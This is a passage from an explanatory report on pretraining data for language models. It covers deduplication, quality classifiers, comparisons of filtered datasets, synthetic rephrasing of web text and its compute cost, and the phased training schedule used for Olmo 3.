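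Repeated text takes up compute and makes a model more likely to memorize. Larger models may be more sensitive to it. Penedo and colleagues cite a finding that a hundred copies of a passage harm a model of one billion parameters, while just a few might harm a model of 175 billion. But people tend to copy good pages, so the number of copies is weak evidence of quality. The Olmo developers removed all the duplicates anyway, then repeated the documents that a classifier rated highest.

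They sorted the remaining 8 trillion tokens into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 levels of quality. To find the best mixture, they trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens mixed in different proportions. They then fitted a formula that predicts test results from the proportions and searched it for the best ones. The winning mixture contained much more science, mathematics and software than the web does. Billion-parameter models trained on it did worse than models trained on the natural mixture on only 13 of 54 tasks, and never by much. The final 5.9 trillion tokens are 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code, with small amounts of mathematics and encyclopedias.

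### How to build a quality classifier

Rules can filter out spam, but they can't separate clear explanations from dull product pages, so developers train a classifier on examples of good and ordinary text. They use it to score every document and keep those with the highest scores. The classifier must use little compute per document because it runs on the whole collection.

Li and colleagues filtered web text with fastText, a program that scores a document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them ordinary web pages and half good examples. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The team kept the highest-scoring 10% of documents and called the result DCLM-Baseline. In tests on models with 1.4 billion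 parameters, fastText beat more elaborate methods, including asking a language model whether each document was useful.

The choice of examples of good text made a large difference. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 on CORE when the examples came from Wikipedia and 41.0 when they were the instructions and simple explanations. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited help in picking text that improves a model.

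*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational value. Its developers had Llama 3 70B, a large language model, grade a sample of pages. Grading every page this way would have cost far too much, so they trained a linear formula to predict the grades from an embedding, a list of numbers that a smaller model produces to summarize each page. Scoring 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on an H100 chip, or about $12,000 at $2 an hour, and left 1.3 trillion tokens. By comparison, Li and colleagues estimate that training a 7-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens takes 7,300 H100 hours.

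Both methods depend on someone's idea of what good text looks like. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) instead chose its classifier's training examples by testing their effect on a model, and used classifiers to reduce the computation these tests needed. It reports that small models trained from scratch on the result, about a trillion English tokens selected from FineWeb, outperformed those trained on FineWeb-Edu. The evidence does not extend to large models.

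### What the classifier rewards

It is natural to think that a classifier finds text similar to its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half right. An ideal classifier gives document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where the two terms are how common such a document is among the good examples and on the web. Suppose one kind of page accounts for 20 in a million of both. Its score is 0.5. Another kind accounts for 5 in a million of the good examples but only 0.5 in a million web pages, so its score is 0.91. The classifier prefers the second kind, although the first is four times as common among the good examples. A high score therefore also means that a page is unlike most of the web.

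Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly strictly filtered text. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally improved, while the loss on the classifier's own good examples first fell and then rose. For two of the sets of examples, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

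In another experiment, they kept the top 20% of a web collection, which gave them a "good" set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1%. They then used the same set to teach a new classifier, and a second model trained on the 1% of text that classifier scored highest reached 53.8%. Filtering therefore worked better than just training on more of the "good" text.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether high classifier scores indicate quality in a more general sense. If one text is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean text should learn faster than a model trained on the messy text, and do better even on the messy text. This was mostly true when they made text messy by shuffling the words of some documents, but not when they used the classifier to rank text. They conclude that the classifier makes the training text more like the benchmarks, partly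 in style and subject. That is useful if the benchmarks measure what users want, but it makes any data multiplier calculated from benchmark scores alone less reliable.

### The same model on different text

Before DataComp-LM, datasets were hard to compare because each developer trained a different model with a different recipe. Li and colleagues kept the recipe the same and changed only the text. They provided a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, five sizes of training run from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, and 53 tests, then ran 416 experiments.

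A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens from one of four older public datasets scored 34.2 on CORE with C4, 35.0 with Dolma, 35.3 with RedPajama and 36.9 with RefinedWeb. RefinedWeb scored highest even though, unlike Dolma and RedPajama, it has no added books or encyclopedias. The table compares two newer datasets with Llama 2, whose training text Meta has not published.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Training tokens (trillion) | CORE | MMLU | All 53 tests |
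|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 | 38.7 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 | 41.9 | 37.3 | 24.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.14 | 44.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.28 | 48.9 | 50.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 34.1 |

Doubling the text raised the CORE score by 3.2 points with FineWeb-Edu and 4.8 with DCLM-Baseline. At that rate, the 2.7-point gap between C4 and RefinedWeb corresponds to a compute multiplier of roughly 1.5 to 1.8. This fits the observation by Gundlach and colleagues that most older web datasets in the study lie within 3× of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

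The step from C4 to DCLM-Baseline is larger, at 9.9 points, and is worth a factor of 4 to 9. But in the tests that compared classifiers, the same filter scored 41.0 at this size instead of 44.1, which would reduce the factor to about 3 to 4.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 10× gain to DataComp-LM. The paper's main comparisons, which are with complete models from other developers, show somewhat smaller gains. In one, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline beat Llama 2 by 5 points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute. The paper's table shows this lead, but it also shows the two models level on CORE and Llama 2 ahead on the average of all 53 tests, so the multiplier on that average is less than 7.

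In the other comparison, a model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline, came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute, scoring 63.7 on MMLU against 66.2. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, when about 20 per parameter makes the best use of training compute. Meta trained a small model for this long because small models take less compute to run, so the comparison overstates how much compute the better text saved.

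The gain also depends on the test. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 26.3 on MMLU, barely above the 25 expected from guessing among four answers. A little more or better text can raise a model above that level, which makes the difference between datasets look dramatic. DCLM-Baseline's advantage on general language tests did not extend to programming and mathematics, and Li and colleagues had to add special collections for those.

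Two groups ranked the same two datasets in opposite orders on MMLU. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models trained on DCLM-Baseline scored far higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. *SmolLM2* (2025), the report on a small open model, compared models trained on 350 billion tokens of each and found that FineWeb-Edu gave better results on MMLU and other knowledge tests. The two groups used different training recipes and probably also posed the questions differently. The SmolLM2 developers chose a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM, which nearly matched FineWeb-Edu alone on the knowledge tests and kept DCLM's more conversational text.

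Mixing curated sources into web text does not always help. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the text with Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers, the CORE score rose by 2.2 points for C4 but fell by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. The curated sources were better than poorly filtered web pages but not better than well-filtered ones.

The gain probably does not come from the filter favouring pages that contain the test questions. When Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they could find with MMLU and HellaSwag from the training data and trained the model again, both scores rose slightly.

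### Fewer tokens, more repetition

A strict filter can leave too little text for the largest training runs. Each pool in DataComp-LM holds 57 times as many tokens as the training run uses, so a developer can discard 98% of it without repeating a page. But DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and the whole 240-trillion-token pool is only seven times as large. The filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run of that length would have to go through it about nine times.

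A model learns less from a page the second time it trains on it. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) cites an earlier finding that, for a fixed compute budget, developers can repeat text about four times before it becomes much less useful than new text. It also compared strictly filtered text, repeated as needed, with larger, more loosely filtered collections. Too much repetition made models worse whichever dataset they trained on, and the paper recommends looser filters for runs with a lot of compute.

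Models that match images with captions show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested a filter that keeps about 10% of the image–caption pairs. Early in training, the filtered set gave an accuracy 7.5% higher than the full set. This advantage shrank as training went on, and by the time the model had seen each pair in the filtered set about 32 times, the full set gave higher accuracy.

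For language models, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured how the best share of text to keep changes with compute (C) when documents are ranked by how closely they match a set of benchmarks. On a version of RefinedWeb, the best share in percent was about 0.006 × C^0.14. On Nemotron-CC, a newer collection, it grew faster, in proportion to C^0.25. The table shows values calculated from both formulas.

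| Training compute (FLOP) | Best share of RefinedWeb | Best share of Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 5% |
| 10²³ | 10% | 30% |
| 10²⁶ | 26% | all of it |

The values for 10²³ FLOP are the paper's own predictions, and the last row extrapolates the formulas much further. The values for the two collections already differ by a factor of three at 10²³, so the best filter for one collection may be a poor choice for another, though both formulas give the same direction of change. The formulas apply to text that has already been cleaned, so "all of it" does not mean the raw web.

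### Training on the unfiltered web

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether a large enough model needs any filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the DataComp-LM pool, applied five filters to it, and trained larger and larger models for longer and longer runs on each version. They measured the loss on held-out English text from ordinary web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbooks.

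| Filter | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% |

The unfiltered text was the worst of the six with little compute, but it became the best for models of at least 330 million parameters trained with enough passes through the text. It never became the best for a 15-million-parameter model, even after 100 billion tokens of training.

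Mohri and colleagues also added junk on purpose. In one test, they added extra web pages with the words shuffled, which preserved only each page's vocabulary. The 330-million-parameter model ended up better when they added twice the pool's size in shuffled pages than when they added none. When they added eight times the pool's size, it had not caught up after 100 billion tokens, but its loss was still falling.

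Pages with their words shuffled can still help because a scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" keeps "France" and "Paris" together. Random strings of letters, which contain no information, did less damage as the models grew.

Mohri and colleagues propose spare capacity as the explanation. A model that can fit only one pattern will fit junk if junk dominates its training text, but a model with more room can store the junk separately from the useful text, so the junk no longer interferes. Spare capacity doesn't solve the problem of false statements, since a model whose training text often gives Copenhagen as the capital of France will learn that. In a small check of web pages on four exam subjects, a language model found at least ten times as many pages that supported the right answer as pages that contradicted it.

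The experiment puts strict filters at a disadvantage. DCLM-Baseline's filter keeps 2.1% of the 670 million tokens, or only 14 million, which a long training run repeats thousands of times. The experiment also mainly measures loss, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that classifiers can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss.

With a larger pool of text, a model must train for longer before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. For a model of a billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to the full 240 trillion tokens and estimated that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP. They reached that figure in two ways, which imply very different training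 runs. With four passes through the pool, 6ND gives a model of about 170 trillion parameters. With 600 tokens per parameter, it gives 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes.

The billion-parameter model's last crossing came at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the estimate extends the trend more than a billionfold. If the largest runs now use nearly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and keep growing fivefold a year, they would reach 10³⁰ in a little over five years. Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to matter when compute is limited. They did not test mixtures of experts or post-training, and they note that the crossing could move further away if developers add synthetic text or rewrite discarded pages instead of repeating good ones.

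### Filtering in large runs

The evidence for looser filters at larger scale is good, because studies with different methods agree that the best share of text to keep grows with compute. The evidence for using no filter is much weaker. In DataComp-LM, dataset rankings at the smallest size had a correlation of 0.84 with those at 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and rankings at the next size up had a correlation of 0.96. Small tests therefore predict much of the ranking at larger scale, but less as the gap in compute widens. A strict filter's compute multiplier measured at 10²¹ FLOP probably overstates what the filter would save at 10²⁶. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grows with compute.

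Training Olmo 3's largest model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula, yet its developers used only 1.2% of the original documents. In a test that drew 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, repeating the best 5% several times and including the next best text once worked better than using the top quarter once. For the final run, the developers set a separate curve for each topic for how many copies of a page to include at each quality level, with up to seven copies of the best pages.

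## What does rewriting text with a language model add?

A developer who is short of good pages can have a language model rewrite each one in several ways instead of training on seven copies of it. The model can also repair pages that a quality filter would discard. DatologyAI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rewritten text or gaining from it. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the practice.

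Researchers call text written by a model synthetic, and there are three ways to produce it. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document, so most of the facts come from the document's author. In generation from a topic or seed, a model gets only a subject or a short extract and writes a textbook chapter or a story from what it learned in training. Cosmopedia, a public collection of about 27 billion tokens, was made this way. In distillation, a stronger model writes answers or reasoning that another model is trained on.

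Developers often mix rewriting existing text with generating new text. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of 8.2 trillion tokens that includes general knowledge written from a list of topics and reasoning exercises written from existing documents. *K2-Horizon* (2026) had two strong open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, invent and carry out tasks, then trained its own model on records of their work.

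### From web page to training text

The table shows an invented web page and two rewrites of it.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Web page | Home > Kitchen > Tips. my nan never let us wash the cast iron pan with soap!! thats cos soap used to have lye in it, normal washing up liquid is fine now. dry it straight away tho or it rusts. Share (14) |
| Encyclopedic prose | Ordinary dish soap is safe for cast-iron pans. The traditional advice against soap dates from a time when it contained lye. Drying the pan straight after washing prevents rust. |
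| Question and answer | Why did people once avoid washing cast iron with soap? Soap used to contain lye. What happens if a washed pan stays wet? It rusts. |

The developer first chooses which pages to rewrite and in what style. For Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* collection, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) turned 403 billion tokens of low-quality pages into encyclopedic prose to remove noise and errors. They rewrote the best pages, 451 billion tokens, in five styles, including question and answer, short summaries and lists of facts. This produced 1.5 trillion tokens, more than three times the original amount.

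A program then cuts long pages into pieces, because rewriting models drop details when the input is long. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method for web text, limited each piece to 300 tokens. Su and colleagues allowed 512 to 2,000, depending on the style. After rewriting, they deleted unfinished rewrites, very short ones, and stock openings that introduce the text as a paraphrase.

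Checks on accuracy are weaker. Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewrites were true or faithful to the originals. Maini and colleagues used a small model to compare the meaning of 1,000 rewrites with that of their sources, and found them more similar than the two halves of a single page. This comparison would catch a rewrite on the wrong subject but would miss an added claim, such as that lye strips the protective coating from a pan.

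The last choice is how much ordinary text to keep. Maini and colleagues used equal amounts of ordinary and rewritten text, because rewritten text contains few typos and a model has to handle those too. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested mixes containing 10% to 90% synthetic text. Every mix did better than ordinary text alone, and those with 60% to 80% synthetic text did best.

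### The main experiments

Each row of the table compares two models that differ only in their training text. The studies used different tests, so scores can't be compared across rows.

| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary text | With rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 300 billion | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| Su and colleagues, low-quality pages | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 52.5 | 54.0 |
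| Su and colleagues, high-quality pages | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 7 billion | 138 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| DatologyAI | 8 billion | 180 billion | 56.6 | 63.7 |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 21 billion | 11.8 | 15.3 |

Maini and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite C4 and reported that this made training about three times faster. They trained their model on about 230 tokens per parameter, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. At that point more web text adds very little, and doubling the amount of C4 from 85 to 170 billion tokens left the average score unchanged. Almost any improvement therefore looks like a large speedup.

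Su and colleagues trained one model on eight passes over the best pages, and another on four passes over the same pages, with rewritten versions replacing the other four. The second model scored 0.9 points higher, a modest gain. Their complete high-quality dataset beat DCLM-Baseline by 3.1 points, but it also used better filters.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, tested a method called REWIRE on pages that had passed simple rules, most of which a classifier would reject. A 70-billion-parameter model worked out what each page was for and then wrote an improved version. The team kept the top tenth of the rewrites and mixed them with the top tenth of the originals. About 82% of the added text came from pages the classifier would have rejected. The gain on the CORE tests rose from 1.0 point for a model with 1 billion parameters to 2.5 points for one with 7 billion. At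 the 4.8 points per doubling of text that Li and colleagues measured, 2.5 points corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.4.

DatologyAI claims the largest gain, for its BeyondWeb method. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb text matched one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a 7.7× speedup. However, RedPajama is barely filtered, while DatologyAI rewrote a carefully selected part of DCLM, so the comparison also reflects better source pages. The speedup over Nvidia's synthetic text was 2.7×.

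The most systematic study, by Niklaus and colleagues in 2026, generated over a trillion tokens to compare prompts, rewriters and source pages. Rewriting pages as mathematical word problems, tables with a question, lists of frequently asked questions or tutorials gave scores of 14.3 to 15.3. Rewriting them as encyclopedic prose gave 13.1, below the 13.8 for DCLM without rewriting. Scores varied by at most 0.5 when the researchers repeated some runs with different random starting points.

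### Why rewriting helps

The gain has four plausible explanations, which can all be partly true. Rewritten text may be cleaner and denser, it may look more like the tests, it may present the same fact in several ways, and the rewriting model may add facts that were not in the original.

DatologyAI separated some of these by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. Half of the tokens always came from good web pages, and only the other half changed.

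| Other half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same good pages again | 45.5 |
| Low-quality pages | 45.6 |
| Summaries of the good pages | 46.7 |
| Cosmopedia | 47.1 |
| Low-quality pages, rewritten | 48.6 |
| The good pages, rewritten | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

Summaries put the same information into fewer words, so their gain of about one point comes from density alone. They did almost as well as Cosmopedia, whose textbooks came from a much larger model. The other rewrites gained about three points more than summaries, so something besides density must matter.

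Much of the gain from rewriting probably comes from format. Maini and colleagues rewrote the same pages in two formats, and the average score was 46.7 for encyclopedic prose and 48.4 for questions and answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that Nvidia's question-and-answer text raised a 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 25 to 38 but hardly changed its CORE score. Niklaus and colleagues' table format raised the score on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, by 18.7 points, which alone added 1.6 points to their 12-test average. The same rewrites lowered the score on HellaSwag, which uses ordinary prose.

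A format can also be useful outside the tests, since people do ask chat assistants questions. DatologyAI isolated the format's effect without rewriting text, by raising the share of naturally conversational pages from under 4% to 50%. The score rose by 0.9 points, which suggests that resemblance to the tests is not the whole explanation either.

The evidence is mixed on whether several phrasings of one fact help. Maini and colleagues repeated a small text collection about ten times, replacing words with synonyms or deleting words at random in each pass. This did much worse than rewriting with a language model, so superficial variety is not enough. Adding encyclopedic rewrites to question-and-answer rewrites did not raise their models' test scores. DatologyAI found that over longer training runs, the gain from a single style levelled off while the gain from varied styles kept growing.

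**Knowledge from the rewriter** is harder to rule out. Larger models know more, so a larger rewriter should produce better training text if it is passing on facts. Niklaus and colleagues found that scores rose from 13.8 to 15.3 when the rewriter grew from 270 million to 1 billion parameters, then fell to 14.8 at 27 billion. The pattern was similar when the model in training had 6.2 billion parameters. In DatologyAI's tests, the gain levelled off at about 3 billion parameters, and the best training text came from the rewriter with the lowest benchmark score of the four tested. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* found larger differences between families of rewriters than between sizes.

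But Maini and colleagues' model scored 44 instead of 34 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and they suggest that the rewriter had corrected errors in the pages. Nguyen and colleagues' prompt gives the rewriter more freedom to add material. Rewritten text raised their 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 32.6 to 44.7, while doubling the supply of web pages raised it only to 35.6. Some of that gain may come from knowledge that the 70-billion-parameter rewriter added.

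### What rewriting costs

Rewriting uses chips that could otherwise train the model for longer. Suppose a share s of the training text is synthetic and the model reads each rewritten token once. With T the number of tokens a chip can train on per hour and R the number it can rewrite, rewriting saves compute only if the multiplier is greater than

1 + s × T/R

Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to write FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens. This took 14,700 hours on H100 chips, or about $29,000 at $2 an hour, and each chip wrote 33 million tokens an hour. They list REWIRE's speed as 1.1 million. Li and colleagues' estimate for training a 7-billion-parameter model works out to 38 million tokens an hour. If training time is proportional to model size and half the text is synthetic, the multiplier has to exceed these values:

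| Model in training | Rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters | Rewriter with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 4.3× | about 100× |
| 7 billion | 1.6× | 18× |
| 70 billion | 1.06× | 2.7× |

A small rewriter can therefore save more compute than it uses in a single large run, but a large one usually can't. REWIRE needs even more compute because it discards nine-tenths of what it writes. At 1.1 million tokens per H100 hour, rewriting the 345-billion-token pool would take over 300,000 H100 hours if the rewrites were as long as the originals. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 3,700 H100 hours, and the gain was equivalent to only 1.4×.

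The compute used for rewriting is easier to justify if many models train on the resulting text. Rewriting can also run on scattered idle chips because each page is a separate job, while training needs a tightly connected cluster. Maini and colleagues, who used about 25,000 A100 GPU-hours to rewrite 85 billion tokens, make both points. They report that training their 1.3-billion-parameter model takes about 6,000 GPU-hours, though their reported training speed implies nearly 11,000.

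*RePro* (2025) trained a rewriter to be faithful and fast, and it ran up to 87 times as fast as REWIRE. The paper also tested whether more training would be a better use of the compute. One 1-billion-parameter model trained on rewritten text, and another used the compute that rewriting would have taken to train four times on the best 28.8 billion tokens of ordinary text. The model with rewritten text scored higher in all five groups of tests. However, the comparison is biased towards rewriting, because the other model trained on about 115 tokens per parameter instead of about 20.

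### Borrowed compute

These figures leave out the compute used to train the rewriter. If REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter model was pre-trained on the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3, its pre-training took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a thousand times the compute used to train the largest model in Nguyen and colleagues' main experiments.

The omission matters more in distillation, where the teacher supplies the knowledge as well as the wording. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training, the compute multiplier is 33. But if BERT took 100 units of compute, the first developer to make DistilBERT needed 103 in total and saved nothing. If ten different small models share the teacher, they take 130 units together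 instead of 1,000, and the multiplier is 7.7. It approaches 33 only when very many models share the teacher.

Whether to count the cost of training the teacher depends on the question. A company that can download an open model pays nothing for its training, so 33× fairly describes what the company saves. As with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the same figure is a misleading measure of how much methods have improved, because somebody had to train the teacher first. Rewriting has the same limitation, since a developer in 2019 who knew the method would have had no good model to do the rewriting. Part of what looks like progress in data therefore comes from earlier spending on compute.

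Some of the studies reviewed in Epoch AI's newsletter tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and they still found very high rates of software progress. Compute borrowed from other models therefore does not explain all the high estimates.

### Uniform text, invented facts and repeated generations

A rewriter tends to produce text that is more uniform than web text. When Niklaus and colleagues asked language models for mathematical problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from Alibaba's Qwen 3 began with the same word, while SmolLM2's outputs began in 1,897 different ways. In a smaller sample, only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen 3's, but models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. They conclude that variety matters more than following instructions exactly. The correlation behind this conclusion is weak (−0.29), and most of SmolLM2's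 lead came from reading-comprehension tests.

Uniformity does the most damage when a model is trained only on synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues' model scored 12.3 when trained on tutorials alone and 14.3 when half of the training text was ordinary text. For mathematical problems, the difference was only 0.1. Maini and colleagues found that models trained without real pages were much worse at predicting several kinds of text, including old books and philosophy papers.

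Language models can also invent facts when they rewrite text. After Su and colleagues rewrote their low-quality pages, the average benchmark score rose but the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They suspected that the rewriting had introduced misinformation, though the drop could be noise because they trained only one model on each mixture. Some developers deliberately accept unverified text. *K2-Horizon* does not check the final answer in many of its pipelines and relies instead on variety and real source material. Standard benchmarks would detect few errors in obscure facts, so such errors could be present even when the average score rises.

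The third objection is model collapse, where each generation of models gets worse by learning from the previous one's output. Maini and colleagues cite one study that found synthetic text can harm language models, especially when the cycle of training and generating repeats, and another that found severe collapse in generative models trained on their own output for more than five cycles. Rephrasing avoids most of these conditions because each rewrite starts from a real document, the developer mixes in ordinary pages, and the rewriter is usually a different model.

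These safeguards may weaken over time. Niklaus and colleagues list Qwen 3 among models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens, so text rewritten by Qwen 3 is already partly second-generation synthetic text. The main rephrasing experiments all stop after one round, so they don't show what happens after several.

### Can rewriting replace new text?

Nguyen and colleagues cite a forecast that language models will use up the stock of public internet text between 2026 and 2032. To test the effect of a shortage, they limited the supply of pages so that training had to repeat the best ones four times. They then either added rewritten text or doubled the supply of pages.

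| Model | Limited web text | With rewritten text | Twice the web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

Rewriting helped more than doubling the amount of text at all three sizes, although the result in the middle row depends on a 60:40 mixture, and equal parts gave only 36.4. The small gains from doubling the text show that the shortage was mild. In a test with a more severe shortage, where a 7-billion-parameter model made about eight passes over its smallest dataset, rewriting added 2.3 points.

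Generating more text is less useful than rewriting existing text. DatologyAI trained one model on the same 10 billion tokens twice, and it scored 45.5, while a model trained on 20 billion different tokens scored 46.2. A third model, trained once on the 10 billion tokens and on passages in which a language model had continued web pages, also scored 46.2, so plain continuation was about as good as new pages. But the model that wrote the continuations had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and it may have supplied knowledge that the 10 billion tokens lacked.

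Rewriting can also increase the supply of training text by making poor pages usable, and this works in languages other than English. In *From Data to Device* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote 84 billion tokens of German text with low educational ratings. A model trained only on the rewritten text matched models trained on higher-rated pages. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a set of good pages with rewritten bad ones, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Rewritten good pages raised it to 14.3, so the quality of the source still matters.

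Developers already use synthetic text on a much larger scale than in these experiments. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* claims the company combined over 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion web tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from their partly synthetic collection. It beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU but only 0.5 on the average of ten tests. Neither comparison includes a version of the same model trained without synthetic text, so the benefit at this scale is uncertain.

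A language model that rewrites a page can only use facts from that page or from its own training. Maini and colleagues say that synthetic text speeds up learning but cannot give a model new knowledge. Rewriting can therefore replace repeated copies and some discarded pages, but developers still need new documents to teach a model about recent events or subjects that the web barely covers.

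## Why is training split into phases, and what does each phase add?

Developers choose both which texts a model reads and when it reads them. A modern run starts on a broad mixture of web pages and moves to the best text near the end, while the learning rate falls. Even test runs use this order. When Agrusa and colleagues compared 4-bit recipes, they trained their 8-billion-parameter model on diverse text for 600 billion tokens, then on high-quality text for the last 400 billion. Later phases teach the model to handle long documents, follow instructions and work through hard problems.

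### The schedule of Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* gives unusually complete figures for its 32-billion-parameter model. The last column of the table is the reported number of days multiplied by the number of H100 chips.

| Phase | Text | Tokens | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.5 trillion | 40,700 |
| Mid-training, two parallel runs | mathematics, code, questions, instructions, the best web pages | 100 billion each | 1,500 |
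| Long-context training | long academic papers mixed with mid-training text | 100 billion | 1,000 |
| Example answers, four trial runs | worked answers with reasoning | not given | 1,500 |
| Preferences | pairs of better and worse answers | not given | not given |
| Reinforcement learning, first release | problems, many with checkable answers | not given | not given |
| Reinforcement learning, extension | the same | not given | 4,700 |

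Each phase starts from the parameters the previous one produced. The first release took 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. About nine of those days went to post-training, where the developers ran each step several times to find good settings.

Pre-training used passages of up to 8,192 tokens, and the long-context phase raised the limit to 65,536. Long passages need more computation per token, so most developers leave them until late in training, though the exact point varies. Meta extended Llama 3.1 before mid-training, Alibaba extended Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 after it, and the developers of GLM 4.5 extended their model after training it on example answers.

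### Why late text counts for more

A toy model with one parameter shows the effect. Suppose each batch of text pulls the parameter towards some value, and each step moves it a fraction η of the way there, where η is the learning rate. If the early text pulls towards 0 and the late text towards 1, then after k steps on late text the parameter stands at

1 − (1 − η)ᵏ

With η = 0.01, 100 steps take it to 0.63, no matter how many steps came before. Recent text therefore outweighs earlier text where the two disagree.

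The learning rate η also limits how precisely the parameter can settle, because batches differ and keep moving it around its best value. If the values that batches pull it toward have a standard deviation of σ, the parameter has a standard deviation of σ × √(η/(2 − η)), which is 0.23σ for η = 0.1 and 0.07σ for η = 0.01. Lowering the learning rate to zero removes this variation, and the model settles on whatever it is training on at the time. A real model forgets far less than this toy model, because most of what it learned early does not conflict with the late text.

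Splitting training into phases also lets scarce text make up a larger share of the data in one phase. Synthetic mathematics makes up 19% of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture, or 19 billion tokens. Spread over all of pre-training, the same text would have been 0.3% of the data.

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a late training phase by continuing to train Meta's finished Llama models on mostly mathematical text. The first step used 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, and the second used 20 billion while the rate fell to a tenth. The table gives the average score on four sets of mathematics problems. Its last column is for a branch that mixed short and long worked answers.

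| Llama model | Original | After 200 billion tokens | After 20 billion more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 3.3 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| 3 billion | 10.6 | 21.7 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion | 21.1 | 28.9 | 32.4 |

Per token, the short final step raised the score about five times as much as the long one. The falling learning rate explains only part of this difference, since the final step's text also contained more worked answers.

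### Constant, then falling

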